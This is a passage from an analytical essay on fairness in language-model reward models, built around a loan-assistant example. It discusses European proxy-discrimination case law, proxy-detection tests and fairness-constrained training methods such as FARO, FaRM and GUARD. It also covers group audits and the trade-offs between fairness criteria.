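| First name, for sex | Weak as a full name; strong once the model reduces it to "a woman's name" | A proxy if labelled, since a child's sex affects the name parents choose | A proxy if raters mark women down |
| Dialect, for race | Weak if many in the group don't use it | A proxy if labelled, on a graph where race shapes where and among whom people learn to speak | A proxy only if raters react to the race it suggests |
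| Postcode, for race | Middling as a full postcode; strong once the model groups areas by race | A proxy if labelled and if race affects where people live, but not if the two only share a cause | A proxy only if the area predicts choices through its residents' race |

### Direct discrimination in Europe

European law supports this view more than US law does, because it interprets treating someone worse "on grounds of" a protected characteristic more broadly. *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination* (Weerts, Kelly-Lyth and colleagues, 2024) compares the two. In the US, disparate treatment requires either intent or an explicit classification by a protected attribute, so most scholars have assumed that developers avoid it by leaving the attribute out. European direct discrimination doesn't require intent or moral fault, and it covers criteria that don't name the attribute.

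The leading example is *Dekker*, which the Court of Justice of the European Union decided in 1990. A Dutch training centre turned down the candidate it thought best for a job because she was pregnant and its insurer would not cover the cost of her leave. The centre had a financial motive and no apparent hostility to women. The Court still held that this was direct sex discrimination, because only women can be turned down for being pregnant. In the language of later cases, pregnancy is "inextricably linked" to sex.

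Under *Dekker*, a reward model could also pass an attribute swap and still lead to direct discrimination. Suppose a loan letter mentions that the applicant is pregnant, and raters, worried about her income, tend to choose "decline". The trained reward model then lowers the margin for any letter containing "pregnant", whether the rest of the letter uses "she" or "he", so an audit that swaps the pronouns finds no bias. An assistant that refused her loan because she was pregnant would, on the Court's reasoning, be treating her worse because of her sex.

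In *CHEZ* (2015), a Bulgarian electricity company had mounted its meters six or seven metres above the ground in a mostly Roma district, where residents could not easily read them, and at about 1.7 metres elsewhere. The company said that people in the district tampered with meters. The Court held that this would be direct discrimination if the company had acted for reasons connected with the ethnic origin of most residents, and left the Bulgarian court to decide whether it had. The shopkeeper who complained was not Roma, but the Court held that she could rely on the ban on discrimination because the measure disadvantaged her along with her Roma neighbours. A bank that gives lower scores to applicants from a particular postcode likewise disadvantages everyone who applies from there.

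If the company's reasons had nothing to do with ethnicity, the high meters could still be indirect discrimination, the European counterpart of disparate impact. An organisation can defend such a rule by showing that it serves a legitimate aim and is a proportionate way to achieve it. Weerts and colleagues give the example of a ride-hailing firm whose face recognition makes more errors for some groups. The firm might argue that no other method would keep passengers safe.

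Direct discrimination can almost never be justified in this way. In *Test-Achats* (2011), the Court ruled against the use of sex in setting insurance premiums, even though sex helps to predict claims. If a bank's use of a cue counts as direct discrimination, the bank can't defend it by proving that the cue predicts repayment, whereas a defence against indirect discrimination would start with that proof. The list of protected characteristics also varies by sector and is longest in employment, so a bank's customers may have less protection than its staff.

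### The two-step test

Weerts and colleagues turn the case law on inextricable links into two questions. The first, about capacity, is whether the criterion is inextricably linked to a protected characteristic. The second, about use, is whether applying the criterion significantly influenced someone's worse treatment, even if it was not the only or main cause.

They find no clear rule for how tight the link must be. British courts, whose law developed alongside the EU's, require an exact correspondence, meaning that everyone the criterion disadvantages has the protected characteristic. In *James v Eastleigh* (1990), a swimming pool gave free entry to people of state pension age, then 60 for women and 65 for men. The rule disadvantaged only men aged 60 to 64, who had to pay when women of the same age did not, so it was direct discrimination even though it left most men unaffected.

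The Court of Justice has varied in how closely it requires a proxy to match a protected attribute. In *WABE* (2021), it held that a workplace ban on all visible religious, political and philosophical signs was not direct discrimination, but that a ban on only large, conspicuous signs could be, because some religions require head coverings. The second ban would also apply to someone wearing a large political badge, so it doesn't match religion exactly. In *Jyske Finans* (2017), a Danish car-finance company had asked a customer born in Bosnia for extra proof of identity. The Court refused to treat country of birth as a stand-in for ethnic origin, which it said depends on many factors.

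Weerts and colleagues think that in most of these cases the courts tend to ask whether the criterion would have applied to the person *but for* the protected characteristic. The candidate in *Dekker* would not have been pregnant but for her sex. A gay applicant in a country without same-sex marriage might be married but for his sexual orientation, so a credit model that rewarded marriage there would discriminate directly. They conclude that direct discrimination needs a deterministic link between the criterion and the protected characteristic, while a statistical link is enough for indirect discrimination. They add that no court has said so outright.

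On this reasoning, a first name is the most likely of the three features in the table to be barred. Maria could plausibly say that her parents would have given her a different name if she had been a boy. A dialect is less likely to be barred, because many members of the group don't use it, some outsiders do, and *Jyske Finans* makes it hard to infer ethnic origin from a single fact. A postcode is the least likely, unless someone chose it because of who lives there, as the Bulgarian court had to consider in *CHEZ*. European law therefore bars a few proxies almost absolutely and lets the bank try to justify the disadvantage that the others cause.

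Features can also be linked to a protected attribute in combination when none of them is linked to it alone. Weerts and colleagues imagine a school that admitted only boys until a certain year. Attendance and age each reveal little about a person's sex, but a rule that requires both attendance and a high enough age can select only men. A letter that mentions a school and a graduation date gives a reward model the same pair of facts. It is an open question how far courts will recognize such combined links.

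The second step is also hard to apply to a reward model. Weerts and colleagues expect that less favourable treatment by an algorithm will usually mean a poorer score, but lowering the scores of both answers to a letter by the same amount has no effect on the applicant. A claimant would have to show that her name or pregnancy changed the margin between the two scores, and that the trained assistant answered her differently as a result.

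### Measuring proxy capacity

The simplest way to measure capacity is to calculate an average association between a feature and an attribute. Weerts and colleagues calculate one for the Adult dataset, a standard set of records from the 1994 US census, in which one column gives each person's relationship to the head of the household. That column's mutual information with sex, a measure of how much one tells about the other, is only 0.271. Yet the "husband" category contains 19,715 men and one woman, and "wife" contains 2,328 women and three men. The average hides this because categories such as "not in family" are mixed.

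Sharma (2026), in *Now You See Me Now You Don't*, proposes a test that looks for the most revealing part of a feature. It divides the feature into regions, which are single categories or ranges of numbers, and finds the region where the protected group has the largest share. The feature counts as a proxy if that share reaches a threshold

$$T = \frac{B\pi}{1-\pi+B\pi},$$

where $\pi$ is the group's share of everyone in the data. $B$ is the Bayes factor, the number of times by which being in the region must multiply the odds that a person belongs to the group.

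Take $B = 19$. If the group makes up half the applicants, $\pi = 0.5$ and

$$T = \frac{19 \times 0.5}{0.5 + 19 \times 0.5} = \frac{9.5}{10} = 0.95.$$

For a group that makes up 3% of applicants,

$$T = \frac{19 \times 0.03}{0.97 + 19 \times 0.03} = \frac{0.57}{1.54} \approx 0.37.$$

The evidence is equally strong in both cases because it multiplies the odds by 19, from 1 to 19 in the first and from about 0.03 to 0.59 in the second. A fixed cutoff of 95% would be much harder for the small group to reach, since a region would have to multiply the group's odds by about 614.

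The test flags the dialect in the example where the two-way measure was 0.10. Everyone who writes in the dialect is Black, so the share in that region is 100%. On the Adult data with $B = 19$, Sharma's test flags "husband" for men and "wife" for women. It also flags work as a private household servant for women, who hold 94% of those jobs.

For small groups, though, the test can flag links that are far from inextricable. It flags birth in the Dominican Republic as a proxy for the census category "other" race, although only 20% of the people born there are in that category. In *Jyske Finans*, the Court rejected country of birth as a stand-in for ethnic origin on principle, and a twentyfold increase in the odds is unlikely to sway a court that follows it. Sharma aims to manage the risk of disparate treatment claims in US lending, so the test need not match European law, but a bank shouldn't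 read a flag as a finding of direct discrimination under that law.

The choice of $B$ also deserves suspicion. Sharma works for Upstart, an online lending marketplace that funded the research and has applied for patents on the methods. The paper leaves $B$ to each organisation and suggests using features that the industry already accepts, such as credit scores, as reference points. A test calibrated that way would tend to clear whatever lenders use now. The formula is ordinary probability, so its validity doesn't depend on who proposed it.

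### Can the rule work on free text?

Most of these methods were designed for tables, in which someone can list the features and test each one. A letter has no such list, because its features include words, spelling, tone, length and any combination of them. Datta and colleagues can search for proxies in a decision tree or a logistic regression because those are short programs with readable steps, which a reward model built on a large language model is not. Weerts and colleagues see the same difficulty in hiring. An auditor can remove the word "women's" from a CV and score it again, but she can't do that with a feminine writing style, because nobody can specify exactly what to change.

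One reply is that she doesn't need a complete list. She can begin with names, dialects and addresses, which have well-known links to protected groups, and change them one at a time to see whether the margin moves. This test finds only the proxies she has thought of. To look for others, Weerts and colleagues suggest training a model to predict the protected attribute from the inputs, using the same type of model as the one under audit. If that model succeeds, the inputs have capacity, though the reward model may not be using it.

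Prince and Schwarcz offer a more drastic reply, which is to allow firms to use only approved factors. The bank could extract income, debts and payment history from each letter and hide the rest from the reward model. This would work for loans but not for a general assistant that writes stories and gives medical information, because no one could draw up a list of approved factors for it.

Sharma suggests screening the text itself. A classifier would estimate the writer's group from the whole input and, if its confidence was too high, a second system would rewrite the input before it reached the language model. Removing a name is easy. Rewriting a dialect into standard English may change what the applicant meant, and Sharma concedes that researchers have not extensively tested the accuracy of such rewriting. It would also treat the dialect as a fault to correct, and Mire and colleagues object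 to existing reward models partly for this reason.

A deeper objection is that almost every feature is a proxy to some degree. Tschantz concludes that a precise ban would either be artificially narrow or "disallow almost all classification". Income differs between men and women, so it has some capacity to act as a proxy for sex, yet a lender can hardly ignore it. Tschantz still finds the term "proxy discrimination" useful as a name for a group of related concerns, but not as a test of which models to prohibit.

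Each of the definitions above answers this objection by limiting the rule. Datta and colleagues set thresholds and let people excuse particular uses. Prince and Schwarcz would allow the use of income as long as it predicts repayment among people of the same sex. European courts apply the near-absolute ban only to proxies that are inextricably linked to a protected attribute. These limits keep the rule from being absurd, but they also make it cover less. The first two also require a separate judgment about which uses are acceptable, which the rule itself was supposed to provide.

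Fagan (2025), writing about US law in *Proxy Discrimination After Students for Fair Admissions*, would accept a decision tool that uses proxies if its total proxy power is the weakest among the alternatives, without setting a fixed limit. This suits reward models fairly well, since developers can train several candidates on the same preference data and, among those that are equally accurate, pick the one that relies least on proxies. But even the best candidate may still rely on proxies too much. Fagan suggests that lawmakers could add caps on proxy power as courts and developers gain experience.

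Another way around the problem is to shift the burden of proof. Tschantz describes a proposal by James Grimmelmann and Daniel Westreich for US employment cases. Once a claimant has shown that a model harms one group more than others, the employer would have to explain why the model works and show that it isn't merely using some factors as a proxy for race. An employer that couldn't would lose the case. Few developers could explain a reward model that well today, so such a rule would push them to use simpler models or keep reward models out of employment decisions.

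Barring proxies also reduces accuracy, though perhaps by less than it seems. Using 2018 census data from California, Sharma trained a model to predict who earned more than \$50,000. The lowest levels of schooling suggested that a person was in the "some other race" category, and the test flagged education at $B = 3$, which requires much weaker evidence than $B = 19$. Dropping education lowered the model's AUC, the chance that it ranks a random high earner above a random low earner, from 0.896 to 0.887. Sharma then adjusted the education values, using the other features, until the largest group share in any region fell from 29% to 16%. This preserved about three quarters of the accuracy that removing education would have lost. But the test checks one feature at a time, so several features that pass can still reveal race in combination. Sharma thinks such combinations are probably essential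 for predicting creditworthiness where it differs between groups.

The case law sets no numerical threshold, which troubles developers more than lawyers. Weerts and colleagues offer their two questions as a way to spot warning signs and caution that passing them doesn't certify a model as lawful. A court will want to know the reason for the treatment, which can be very hard to establish for a reward model. The cases they build on concern rules and decisions made by people. In *CHEZ*, the Bulgarian court could examine what the company had said about Roma customers. If a reward model marks down a postcode, the closest thing to a reason may be the raters' own. They might have distrusted the area because of its residents' ethnicity or its falling house prices, but the preference data record only which answer they chose.

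## The case for comparing results across groups

On the third view, a reward model is fair if the groups do equally well under it, so the bank doesn't need to find out why its raters marked down a postcode. If the assistant approves 70% of white applicants but only 50% of equally creditworthy Black applicants, the Black applicants have lost loans, whether the cause was race, a name, a dialect or some combination of facts that no auditor thought to test.

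Comparing results across groups suits free text, because an auditor doesn't have to list the features of a letter first. It also covers cases that attribute swaps miss. In *Towards Large Language Models that Benefit for All*, Song, Yao and colleagues (2025) point out that swaps assume people state their group and that different groups ask the same questions. Real users rarely state their group, and their questions differ with their circumstances. A model that ignores every word for race or sex passes all the swaps, and Song and colleagues consider that a weaker standard than equal results.

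### What counts as an outcome

Researchers first wrote the usual fairness criteria for systems that give each person a yes or a no. A reward model scores answers, so someone has to decide which number stands for the outcome. For the loan letter, a natural choice is the probability that "approve" beats "decline", which is $\sigma(m(x))$, where $m(x)$ is the reward margin. Demographic parity for groups $a$ and $b$ then requires

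$$\mathbb{E}[\sigma(m(x)) \mid S=a] = \mathbb{E}[\sigma(m(x)) \mid S=b],$$

where $S$ is the applicant's group. Equalized odds requires the same equality twice, once among applicants who would repay and once among those who wouldn't.

These definitions work because every applicant wants the same answer, "approve". Most prompts, such as a request for a bedtime story, have no answer that every user wants, so researchers have compared other outcomes. Song and colleagues compare the groups' mean scores. *Fairness Aware Reward Optimization* (Choi, Subramaniam and colleagues, 2026) compares the probability that the reward model ranks the response a rater preferred above the one the rater rejected. *Not All Voices Are Rewarded Equally* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2025) compares how often the model picks the same response as the group's own members.

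The choice of measure can change whether a reward model appears to discriminate. Suppose raters prefer "approve" on 80% of men's letters and 40% of women's, and the reward model gives a probability of 0.9 to whichever answer the rater chose. By copying the raters' prejudice, the model achieves equal accuracy for both sexes, so it has no gap on the measure that Choi and colleagues call demographic parity. But its average probability of "approve" is 0.74 for men and 0.42 for women.

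Equal accuracy across groups is a better goal when the user is the person the assistant serves. If a reward model is less accurate at identifying good answers for one group, as Mire and colleagues found for text in African American Language, that group gets a worse assistant.

### Fairness Aware Reward Optimization

Choi and colleagues build the comparison into training, with a method they call FARO. Each training example carries a group label $S$. Their measure for group $i$ is

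$$q_i = \mathbb{E}\big[\sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big) \mid S=i\big],$$

the average probability that the model gives to the preferred response. The model must fit the raters' choices as well as it can while keeping $|q_1 - q_i| \le \gamma_i$ for every group $i$, where group 1 is a fixed reference group and $\gamma_i$ is a tolerance. With 60 groups, this takes 59 comparisons instead of 1,770. In exchange, two groups that are each within 0.02 of the reference can be 0.04 apart from each other.

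For equalized odds, the method compares the same probability separately among pairs the model ranks correctly and pairs it ranks wrongly. This is unusual because cases are normally split by their true outcome, such as whether an applicant would repay a loan.

Choi and colleagues use average probabilities because a count of correct rankings doesn't respond to small changes in the model, so training can't improve it step by step. They say that controlling the gap in average probabilities also limits the gap in correct rankings, but an example contradicts this. Suppose the model gives the preferred response a probability of 0.6 on every pair in one group, while in another group it gives 0.8 on half the pairs and 0.4 on the rest. Both averages are 0.6, yet the model ranks every pair correctly in the first group and only half of them in the second.

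The full objective is

$$\min_{\phi}\, \max_{\lambda \ge 0}\; \mathcal{L}(\phi) + \lambda^{\top} C(\phi),$$

where $\phi$ stands for the reward model's parameters, $\mathcal{L}$ is the ordinary preference loss, and $C$ lists how far the model exceeds each tolerance. Each entry in $\lambda$ is a price for breaking one constraint. The algorithm alternates between two steps. It first trains the reward model at the current prices until the objective stops changing much. It then raises the price of every constraint that the model still breaks, up to a cap $R$, and lowers the price of those it meets with room to spare. After $T$ rounds, it averages the parameters from all of them. Wang and colleagues' penalty has a single weight that developers must choose, whereas here the algorithm finds the weights.

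Choi and colleagues prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the remaining violation is at most

$$\rho + \varepsilon_{\text{rounds}} + \varepsilon_{\text{sample}}.$$

The first term, $\rho$, is the error from stopping each round of training early. The second comes from running a limited number of rounds and is roughly proportional to $R/\sqrt{T}$, so running four times as many rounds about halves it. The third is sampling error. It shrinks as $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of examples from the smallest group, and grows slowly as $\delta$ gets smaller. More computing power reduces the first two terms but not the third, which requires more data from the smallest group.

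The proof assumes that averaging several models' parameters can't produce a larger violation than the models have on average. This assumption holds for convex problems but can fail for neural networks. The bound is therefore a useful guide to the sources of error, but it isn't guaranteed to hold for the reward models the team trained.

The clearest numbers come from US census data on employment. The table shows the largest gap between groups, on a scale from 0 to 1, for each kind of training.

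| Constraint during training | Parity gap | Equalized-odds gap | Gap within levels of an allowed attribute |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.037 | 0.112 | 0.062 |
| Demographic parity | 0.007 | 0.111 | 0.047 |
| Equalized odds | 0.012 | 0.073 | 0.067 |
| Parity within levels | 0.018 | 0.105 | 0.042 |

Each constraint did best on its own measure, and accuracy rose slightly, from 87.7% to between 88.4% and 88.9%. But the parity constraint barely changed the equalized-odds gap. Without any constraint, that gap varied so much between runs (a standard deviation of 0.132) that the fall to 0.073 could be noise. The data are also tables of facts about people, and such tables are much simpler than letters.

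For text, the team trained reward models on PRISM, a dataset in which about 1,500 people around the world rated language models' replies and reported their demographics. They then tested the models on BBQ, a set of questions designed to reveal whether a model relies on stereotypes. On questions that give too little information to answer, the bias score of the small model Gemma-2-2B fell from 14.7 to 6.8 under the parity constraint. Phi-3-Mini's fell from 11.9 to 9.2, and Qwen-2.5-1.5B's from 11.4 to 9.1.

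However, the comparison was with the original language models, so some of the improvement may come simply from training on PRISM. Comparing against a reward model trained on the same data without constraints would have shown whether it does. PRISM's labels also describe the people who wrote the prompts and rated the replies, while BBQ tests for bias in a model's answers about people in the text. A bank that used such labels would equalise accuracy across groups of raters but could still treat applicants unequally.

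### A different meaning of "counterfactual fairness"

Choi and colleagues call the last criterion in the table counterfactual fairness. It requires equal averages across groups within each level of an attribute that the model is allowed to use, such as education. In the loan case, women with degrees must do as well on average as men with degrees. The causal notion of the same name concerns what would have happened to a single applicant had she been a man, in which case she might have taken a different degree or none. At one point in an earlier draft, Choi and colleagues called their criterion "conditional fairness", which describes it better.

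Some researchers think the causal notion amounts to comparing groups anyway. Rosenblatt and Witter (2022), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity*, argue that every counterfactually fair algorithm satisfies demographic parity, and that a trivial change makes any algorithm with parity counterfactually fair. Silva (2024), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations*, replies that for any predictor with parity, one can construct a causal story that fits the same data but makes the predictor counterfactually unfair. Kusner and colleagues, in *Counterfactual Fairness* (2017), derived parity from the causal notion only under extra conditions, including that the data reveal the relevant background facts about each person. A loan letter leaves out most of those facts, so Silva's position fits this case better. Even if a bank achieves parity,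 that doesn't show that each woman got the answer she would have got as a man.

### Two audits by group

Song and colleagues wanted to test parity when groups ask different questions, so they needed responses of equal quality on different subjects. They took 2,000 research papers from each of eight academic fields, including physics, economics and computer science. Each prompt gave a paper's title and asked for an abstract, and the response was the paper's real abstract. They treated the fields as occupational groups and reasoned that a fair reward model should give expert-written abstracts the same average score in every field.

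For each of the eight reward models, average scores differed significantly between fields in 23 to 26 of the 28 possible pairs. The largest difference between two fields ranged from 9.78% to 262.89% of the overall mean score, depending on the model. Five models' averages across fields had correlations above 0.8 with those of the largest model, which suggests a shared cause, perhaps similar training data.

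These results are weak evidence about discrimination. An academic field isn't a protected attribute, and abstracts in different fields may differ in ways that raters reasonably care about, such as clarity to an outsider. The larger problem is that Song and colleagues compare raw scores from different prompts. Adding a constant to the score of every response to economics prompts would create a large gap without changing what the policy learns.

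The percentages are even less reliable, because they depend on where a model's scores are centred. If two fields average 1 and 2, the difference is 67% of the mean. Adding 10 to every score cuts that to about 9%, although the model's preferences haven't changed. This undermines Song and colleagues' conclusion, based on these percentages, that better reward models are fairer. The model at the top of the leaderboard had the second-lowest percentage, but the second-highest value on a test statistic that a shift in scores doesn't affect. Scoring a good and a bad abstract for each title, and comparing the margins, would avoid both problems.

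In a more informative audit, Li and colleagues tested nine reward models on PRISM, a dataset whose participants rated several replies to their own prompts. For each group, they calculated the share of response pairs on which the reward model and the participant preferred the same reply. They then recorded the difference between the groups with the highest and lowest agreement for each of nine attributes.

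| Attribute | Smallest gap among the nine models (percentage points) | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|
| Religion | 7.8 | 16.1 |
| English proficiency | 4.2 | 11.1 |
| Ethnicity | 3.5 | 8.4 |
| Location | 2.7 | 8.1 |
| Gender | 0.8 | 5.6 |

This measure depends only on which of two replies gets the higher score, so constants can't distort it. But subtracting the worst group's result from the best group's exaggerates the gap when there are many groups and some are small, as with religion. One model had a 10.1-point gap between religious groups that was not statistically significant, while another had a 5.8-point gap between ethnic groups that was highly significant. Participants also wrote their own prompts, so a reward model may agree less with one group partly because that group's questions were harder to judge.

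In a second test, Li and colleagues asked a language model to answer controversial questions as a member of each group, then had reward models score the answers. Non-religious answers averaged −6.33, Muslim answers −7.08 and Buddhist answers −7.23. All groups answered the same questions, so these differences are margins. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a margin of 0.75 means raters would choose the non-religious answer over the Muslim one about 68% of the time. However, the language model may have written caricatures of Muslim or Buddhist views that deserved low scores.

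### Can one reward model serve every group?

If groups want different things, making a reward model agree equally with each group can lower its average agreement. *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* describes how the usual single reward model lets the majority's preferences dominate. Suppose two groups want the same response on 80% of pairs and opposite responses on the rest, and the larger group supplies 80% of the ratings. A reward model that always sides with the larger group agrees with it on every pair and with the smaller group on 80%. If the model instead sides with each group on half of the disputed pairs, it agrees with both on 90%, but average agreement across all raters falls from 96% to 90%. The paper's remedy is to keep the different patterns of preference separate while the reward model learns.

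Li and colleagues tried to repair a single model instead. Prompting seems unlikely to be enough, since Elle found no evidence that describing a target group in the prompt steers reward models away from their biases. Li and colleagues' method, FaRM, trains the model to give equal scores to paired answers written from different groups' perspectives, and penalizes large changes to its original parameters. In a 3-billion-parameter model, this reduced the average gap in agreement from 5.5 to 3.1 points. But the model's score on a standard test of chat responses fell from 91.6 to 81.8, and its score on harder chat examples fell from 84.9 to 73.9.

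Li and colleagues report that agreement rose for the groups that had been worst off and could fall slightly for others, often majorities, so some of the fairness came from making the model worse for groups it had served well. A supporter of equal results can accept some of this loss if the earlier advantage was undeserved. But if a reward model gets worse for every group, and declines most for the groups it served best, the gap narrows and nobody benefits. An audit should therefore report each group's result as well as the gap.

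*GUARD*, a 2025 workshop paper, presents a way to remove group information from the scores themselves. It trains a reward model to minimise the mutual information between its score $R$ and a sensitive category $G$,

$$I(R;G) = H(G) - H(G \mid R),$$

which is how much knowing the score reduces uncertainty about the category. Mutual information is hard to calculate for a large model, so GUARD uses adversarial training, in which a second model tries to detect the category while the reward model learns to defeat it. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) describes a similar design for faults such as a preference for long answers. There, a small added network predicts the unwanted attribute, and training reduces the information available to it while the ordinary ranking loss preserves what the model knows about preferences.

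Zero mutual information means that scores have the same distribution in every category. This is demographic parity for scores, which is also the target of Wang and colleagues' unconditional penalty. Both have the same loophole, because constant shifts in scores do not change the margins between them. GUARD reduced measured bias on two stereotype tests to near neutral. However, the categories it emphasises are types of harm, including 19 in a safety dataset. Its results therefore show that the technique can work on labelled categories, but provide less evidence about race or sex. *Idea*, a companion paper, lists going beyond discrete categories as an open problem. Dialect would be one example, since people use it to varying degrees.

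### Missing labels and small groups

All of these methods require data on who belongs to which group, which a bank often doesn't have. Song and colleagues chose research papers partly because companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic have not published users' prompts together with demographic data. Li and colleagues acknowledge that privacy and cost may rule out FaRM where labels are missing.

Choi and colleagues suggest inferring the labels with a classifier, or asking a language model to infer them from the prompt. The bank would then be guessing race from names and dialect, the same proxies it is worried about. Supporters can reply that it would use the guesses only to check or train the reward model, not to decide on loans. But if the classifier recognises Black applicants mainly by dialect, it will label those who write in mainstream English as white, and an audit could miss any harm done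 to them. Asking a sample of applicants to volunteer their race would give better labels, if those who agree resemble those who don't. Whether US law would let the bank train on such labels is a separate question.

Even accurate labels don't help much when a group is small. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) reports tests that imposed demographic parity on ordinary classifiers after training. On one law school dataset, the gap between groups fell by 96–97%. On COMPAS, a dataset of US criminal defendants, two of the three models got worse, and groups with fewer than 30 test records determined the results. In health data, one model's gap nearly tripled, from 0.089 to 0.253. Sampling error affects reward models in the same way as these classifiers, as the third term in FARO's bound shows.

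### Equal averages, unequal treatment

A group's average can look fine while many of its members are treated badly. Suppose a reward model leads a bank to approve the most creditworthy half of its male applicants and a random half of its female applicants. Approval rates are equal, but a woman with an excellent record can be rejected while a woman with a poor one is approved. Rosenblatt and Witter propose a partial remedy: requiring fairness methods to preserve the ranking of individuals within each group.

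Comparing results for one attribute at a time can also miss unfairness to combinations of groups. Suppose the bank approves every Black man and every white woman but no Black women or white men. If all four groups are the same size, the approval rate is 50% for each race and each sex. FARO allows checks on combinations too, but the number of groups grows quickly, as with Wang and colleagues' 60 bins, and the smallest may have too few members to measure.

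Matsui Smola and Smola (2026) prove in *The Pokémon Theorem* that no finite list of such checks can certify fairness. They represent the difference between two groups' data as a vector $\delta$ in a high-dimensional space. Each check measures $\delta$ along one direction, and the model passes if the result is zero. A finite list covers only some directions, so a nonzero $\delta$ can be perpendicular to all of them. Some further check then detects the difference.

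This means a clean audit is not proof. But the theorem is less damaging than it sounds, because it counts any difference between the groups' data, including many that nobody would call unfair, such as men's letters mentioning football more often. Matsui Smola and Smola also show that, under standard assumptions, well-chosen checks leave less and less room for hidden differences. A bank can start with the groups and results that matter most.

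Developers can also use group results only to test a model, and train it by a different rule. In *Guiding LLM Decision-Making with Fairness Reward Models*, Hall, Subbiah and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to recognise individual reasoning steps that rely on stereotypes. A language model then produced several chains of reasoning for each decision, and chains with less biased steps got more weight in the final vote. Nothing in this procedure forces groups' results to match. Yet on COMPAS, the gap between Black and white defendants in false predictions of reoffending fell by 25% to 75%, with no loss of accuracy. The labels came from another language model, which agreed with human judgments 75% of the time, while humans agreed with each other 88% of the time. The group comparison provides evidence that the method worked without depending on those labels.

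### Legitimate differences and conflicting criteria

The oldest objection to demographic parity is that groups can differ for acceptable reasons. The standard example is graduate admissions at Berkeley in 1973. Women were admitted at a lower rate overall, largely because they applied more often than men to departments that rejected most applicants. *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* (2025) notes that demographic parity is vulnerable to this effect, known as Simpson's paradox.

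The same could happen at the bank. Suppose it approves 80% of small loans and 30% of large ones, whatever the applicant's sex. If 80% of men and 20% of women ask for small loans, it approves 70% of men and 40% of women. The gap disappears when we compare applicants for the same size of loan, as the conditional criterion in FARO does. But someone must decide that loan size is an acceptable reason for the gap. If the bank's staff had steered women towards large loans, conditioning on size would hide the discrimination.

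Equalized odds handles legitimate differences in another way, by comparing applicants who would repay with others who would repay. It then conflicts with demographic parity whenever base rates differ, meaning that a larger share of one group would repay. Let $p_1$ and $p_2$ be those shares. Equalized odds requires the average score among people who would repay, $u$, to be the same in both groups, and likewise the average among people who wouldn't, $v$. The difference between the groups' overall averages is then

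$$\big[p_1 u + (1-p_1)v\big] - \big[p_2 u + (1-p_2)v\big] = (p_1-p_2)(u-v).$$

Demographic parity requires this to be zero. If $p_1 \neq p_2$, then $u = v$, so people who would repay get the same average score as people who wouldn't.

A third criterion, calibration, requires a score to mean the same thing in every group. If the bank gives applicants a 70% chance of repaying, about 70% of them should repay, whatever their group. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proves that a calibrated score can also have equal averages across groups, both among applicants who repay and among those who don't, only if prediction is perfect or base rates are equal. The COMPAS dispute was about this conflict. ProPublica found that the tool labelled Black defendants who did not reoffend as high risk nearly twice as often as white defendants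 who did not reoffend, and its developer replied that its scores were calibrated.

If 80% of one group and 60% of another would repay a loan, a bank can satisfy equalized odds by approving 90% of those who would repay and 20% of those who wouldn't in each group. It would then approve 76% of the first group and 62% of the second. Among the people it approves, about 95% of the first group and 87% of the second would repay, so approval implies a different chance of repayment in each group.

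One reply is that the conflict is often small in practice. In the example, the gap in approvals is 14 points, which is the 20-point difference in base rates multiplied by 0.7. With a 2-point difference, the gap would be 1.4 points, which a bank might tolerate. *Embracing Contradiction* (2025) cites tests on 18 real datasets in which the trade-off was often smaller than the theorems imply. Kleinberg and colleagues proved that approximate versions of their conditions also conflict, but all of the conditions can nearly hold when the base rates are close.

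Another reply is that base rates can change. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) models people who change their behavior in response to how a system classifies them. In this model, a well-designed system can make the groups' base rates equal, which removes the conflict. For example, loan applicants who expect to be judged fairly may have more reason to keep a good credit record. But this would take years, and the bank has to choose a criterion before then.

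A bank using a reward model may not know the base rates of repayment. Its data show how often raters preferred "approve" for each group, and prejudice can create a difference in those preferences that doesn't exist in repayment. If so, equalized odds measured against the raters' choices would preserve the prejudice, and demographic parity would work against it. If the difference in repayment is real, demographic parity would make the bank lend to more people who can't repay, or turn away more who can. Kleinberg and colleagues say that parity is sometimes a central goal but that in risk assessment it is often "neither feasible nor desirable". The bank can't learn from the scores whether the groups really differ in repayment. To choose a criterion, it has to decide which facts about an applicant bear on the loan and whether its raters judged them fairly.

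## The case for letting the task decide

On the fourth view, whether a reward model should respond to someone's group depends on what the person needs. Suppose a 30-year-old asks a medical assistant which cancer screening is due. The reward model should score a reply that recommends cervical screening above one that omits it if the patient is a woman, and below it if the patient is a man. A reward model with equal margins for both patients would prefer the same reply for both, so one of them would get bad advice. In the loan case, the applicant's sex doesn't affect which answer is right, so the margin between "approve" and "decline" should stay the same.

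### Difference awareness

Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, reviewed 37 fairness benchmarks for language models and found that 32 treat any difference between groups as a fault. They built eight new benchmarks of 2,000 multiple-choice questions each. In each, half the questions call for singling out one group and half for treating the groups alike.

Four of the benchmarks are descriptive: facts or existing law determine the answer. One question is whether a synagogue hiring an executive director may restrict its search to Reform Jews, which US law allows. The other four are normative and based on values that the team states openly. The affirmative action benchmark, for instance, is based on the view that employers should correct for past discrimination. By that standard, employers should make an extra effort to recruit Black Americans into well-paid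 jobs where they are underrepresented, but not into low-paid jobs where no group is especially underrepresented.

Each model gets two scores. Difference awareness is the share of different-treatment questions on which the model picks the correct group. Contextual awareness is

$$\frac{A}{A + W},$$

where $A$ is the number of those correct picks and $W$ is the number of equal-treatment questions on which the model wrongly singles out a group. A model that singled out a group every time, and always chose correctly when a difference was warranted, would score 1 on difference awareness but only 0.5 on contextual awareness.

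The team tested ten models in late 2024. Gemma-2 9B and GPT-4o scored at least 0.95 on two standard bias benchmarks but rarely above 0.75 on the new ones. More capable models scored higher on contextual awareness but not on difference awareness.

When Wang, Phan and colleagues then told three of the larger models to be unbiased or to disregard protected attributes, difference awareness fell on nearly every benchmark. For example, a model that had correctly said women were overrepresented in an occupation would now answer that neither sex was. Prompts that encouraged more differentiation raised difference awareness but lowered contextual awareness.

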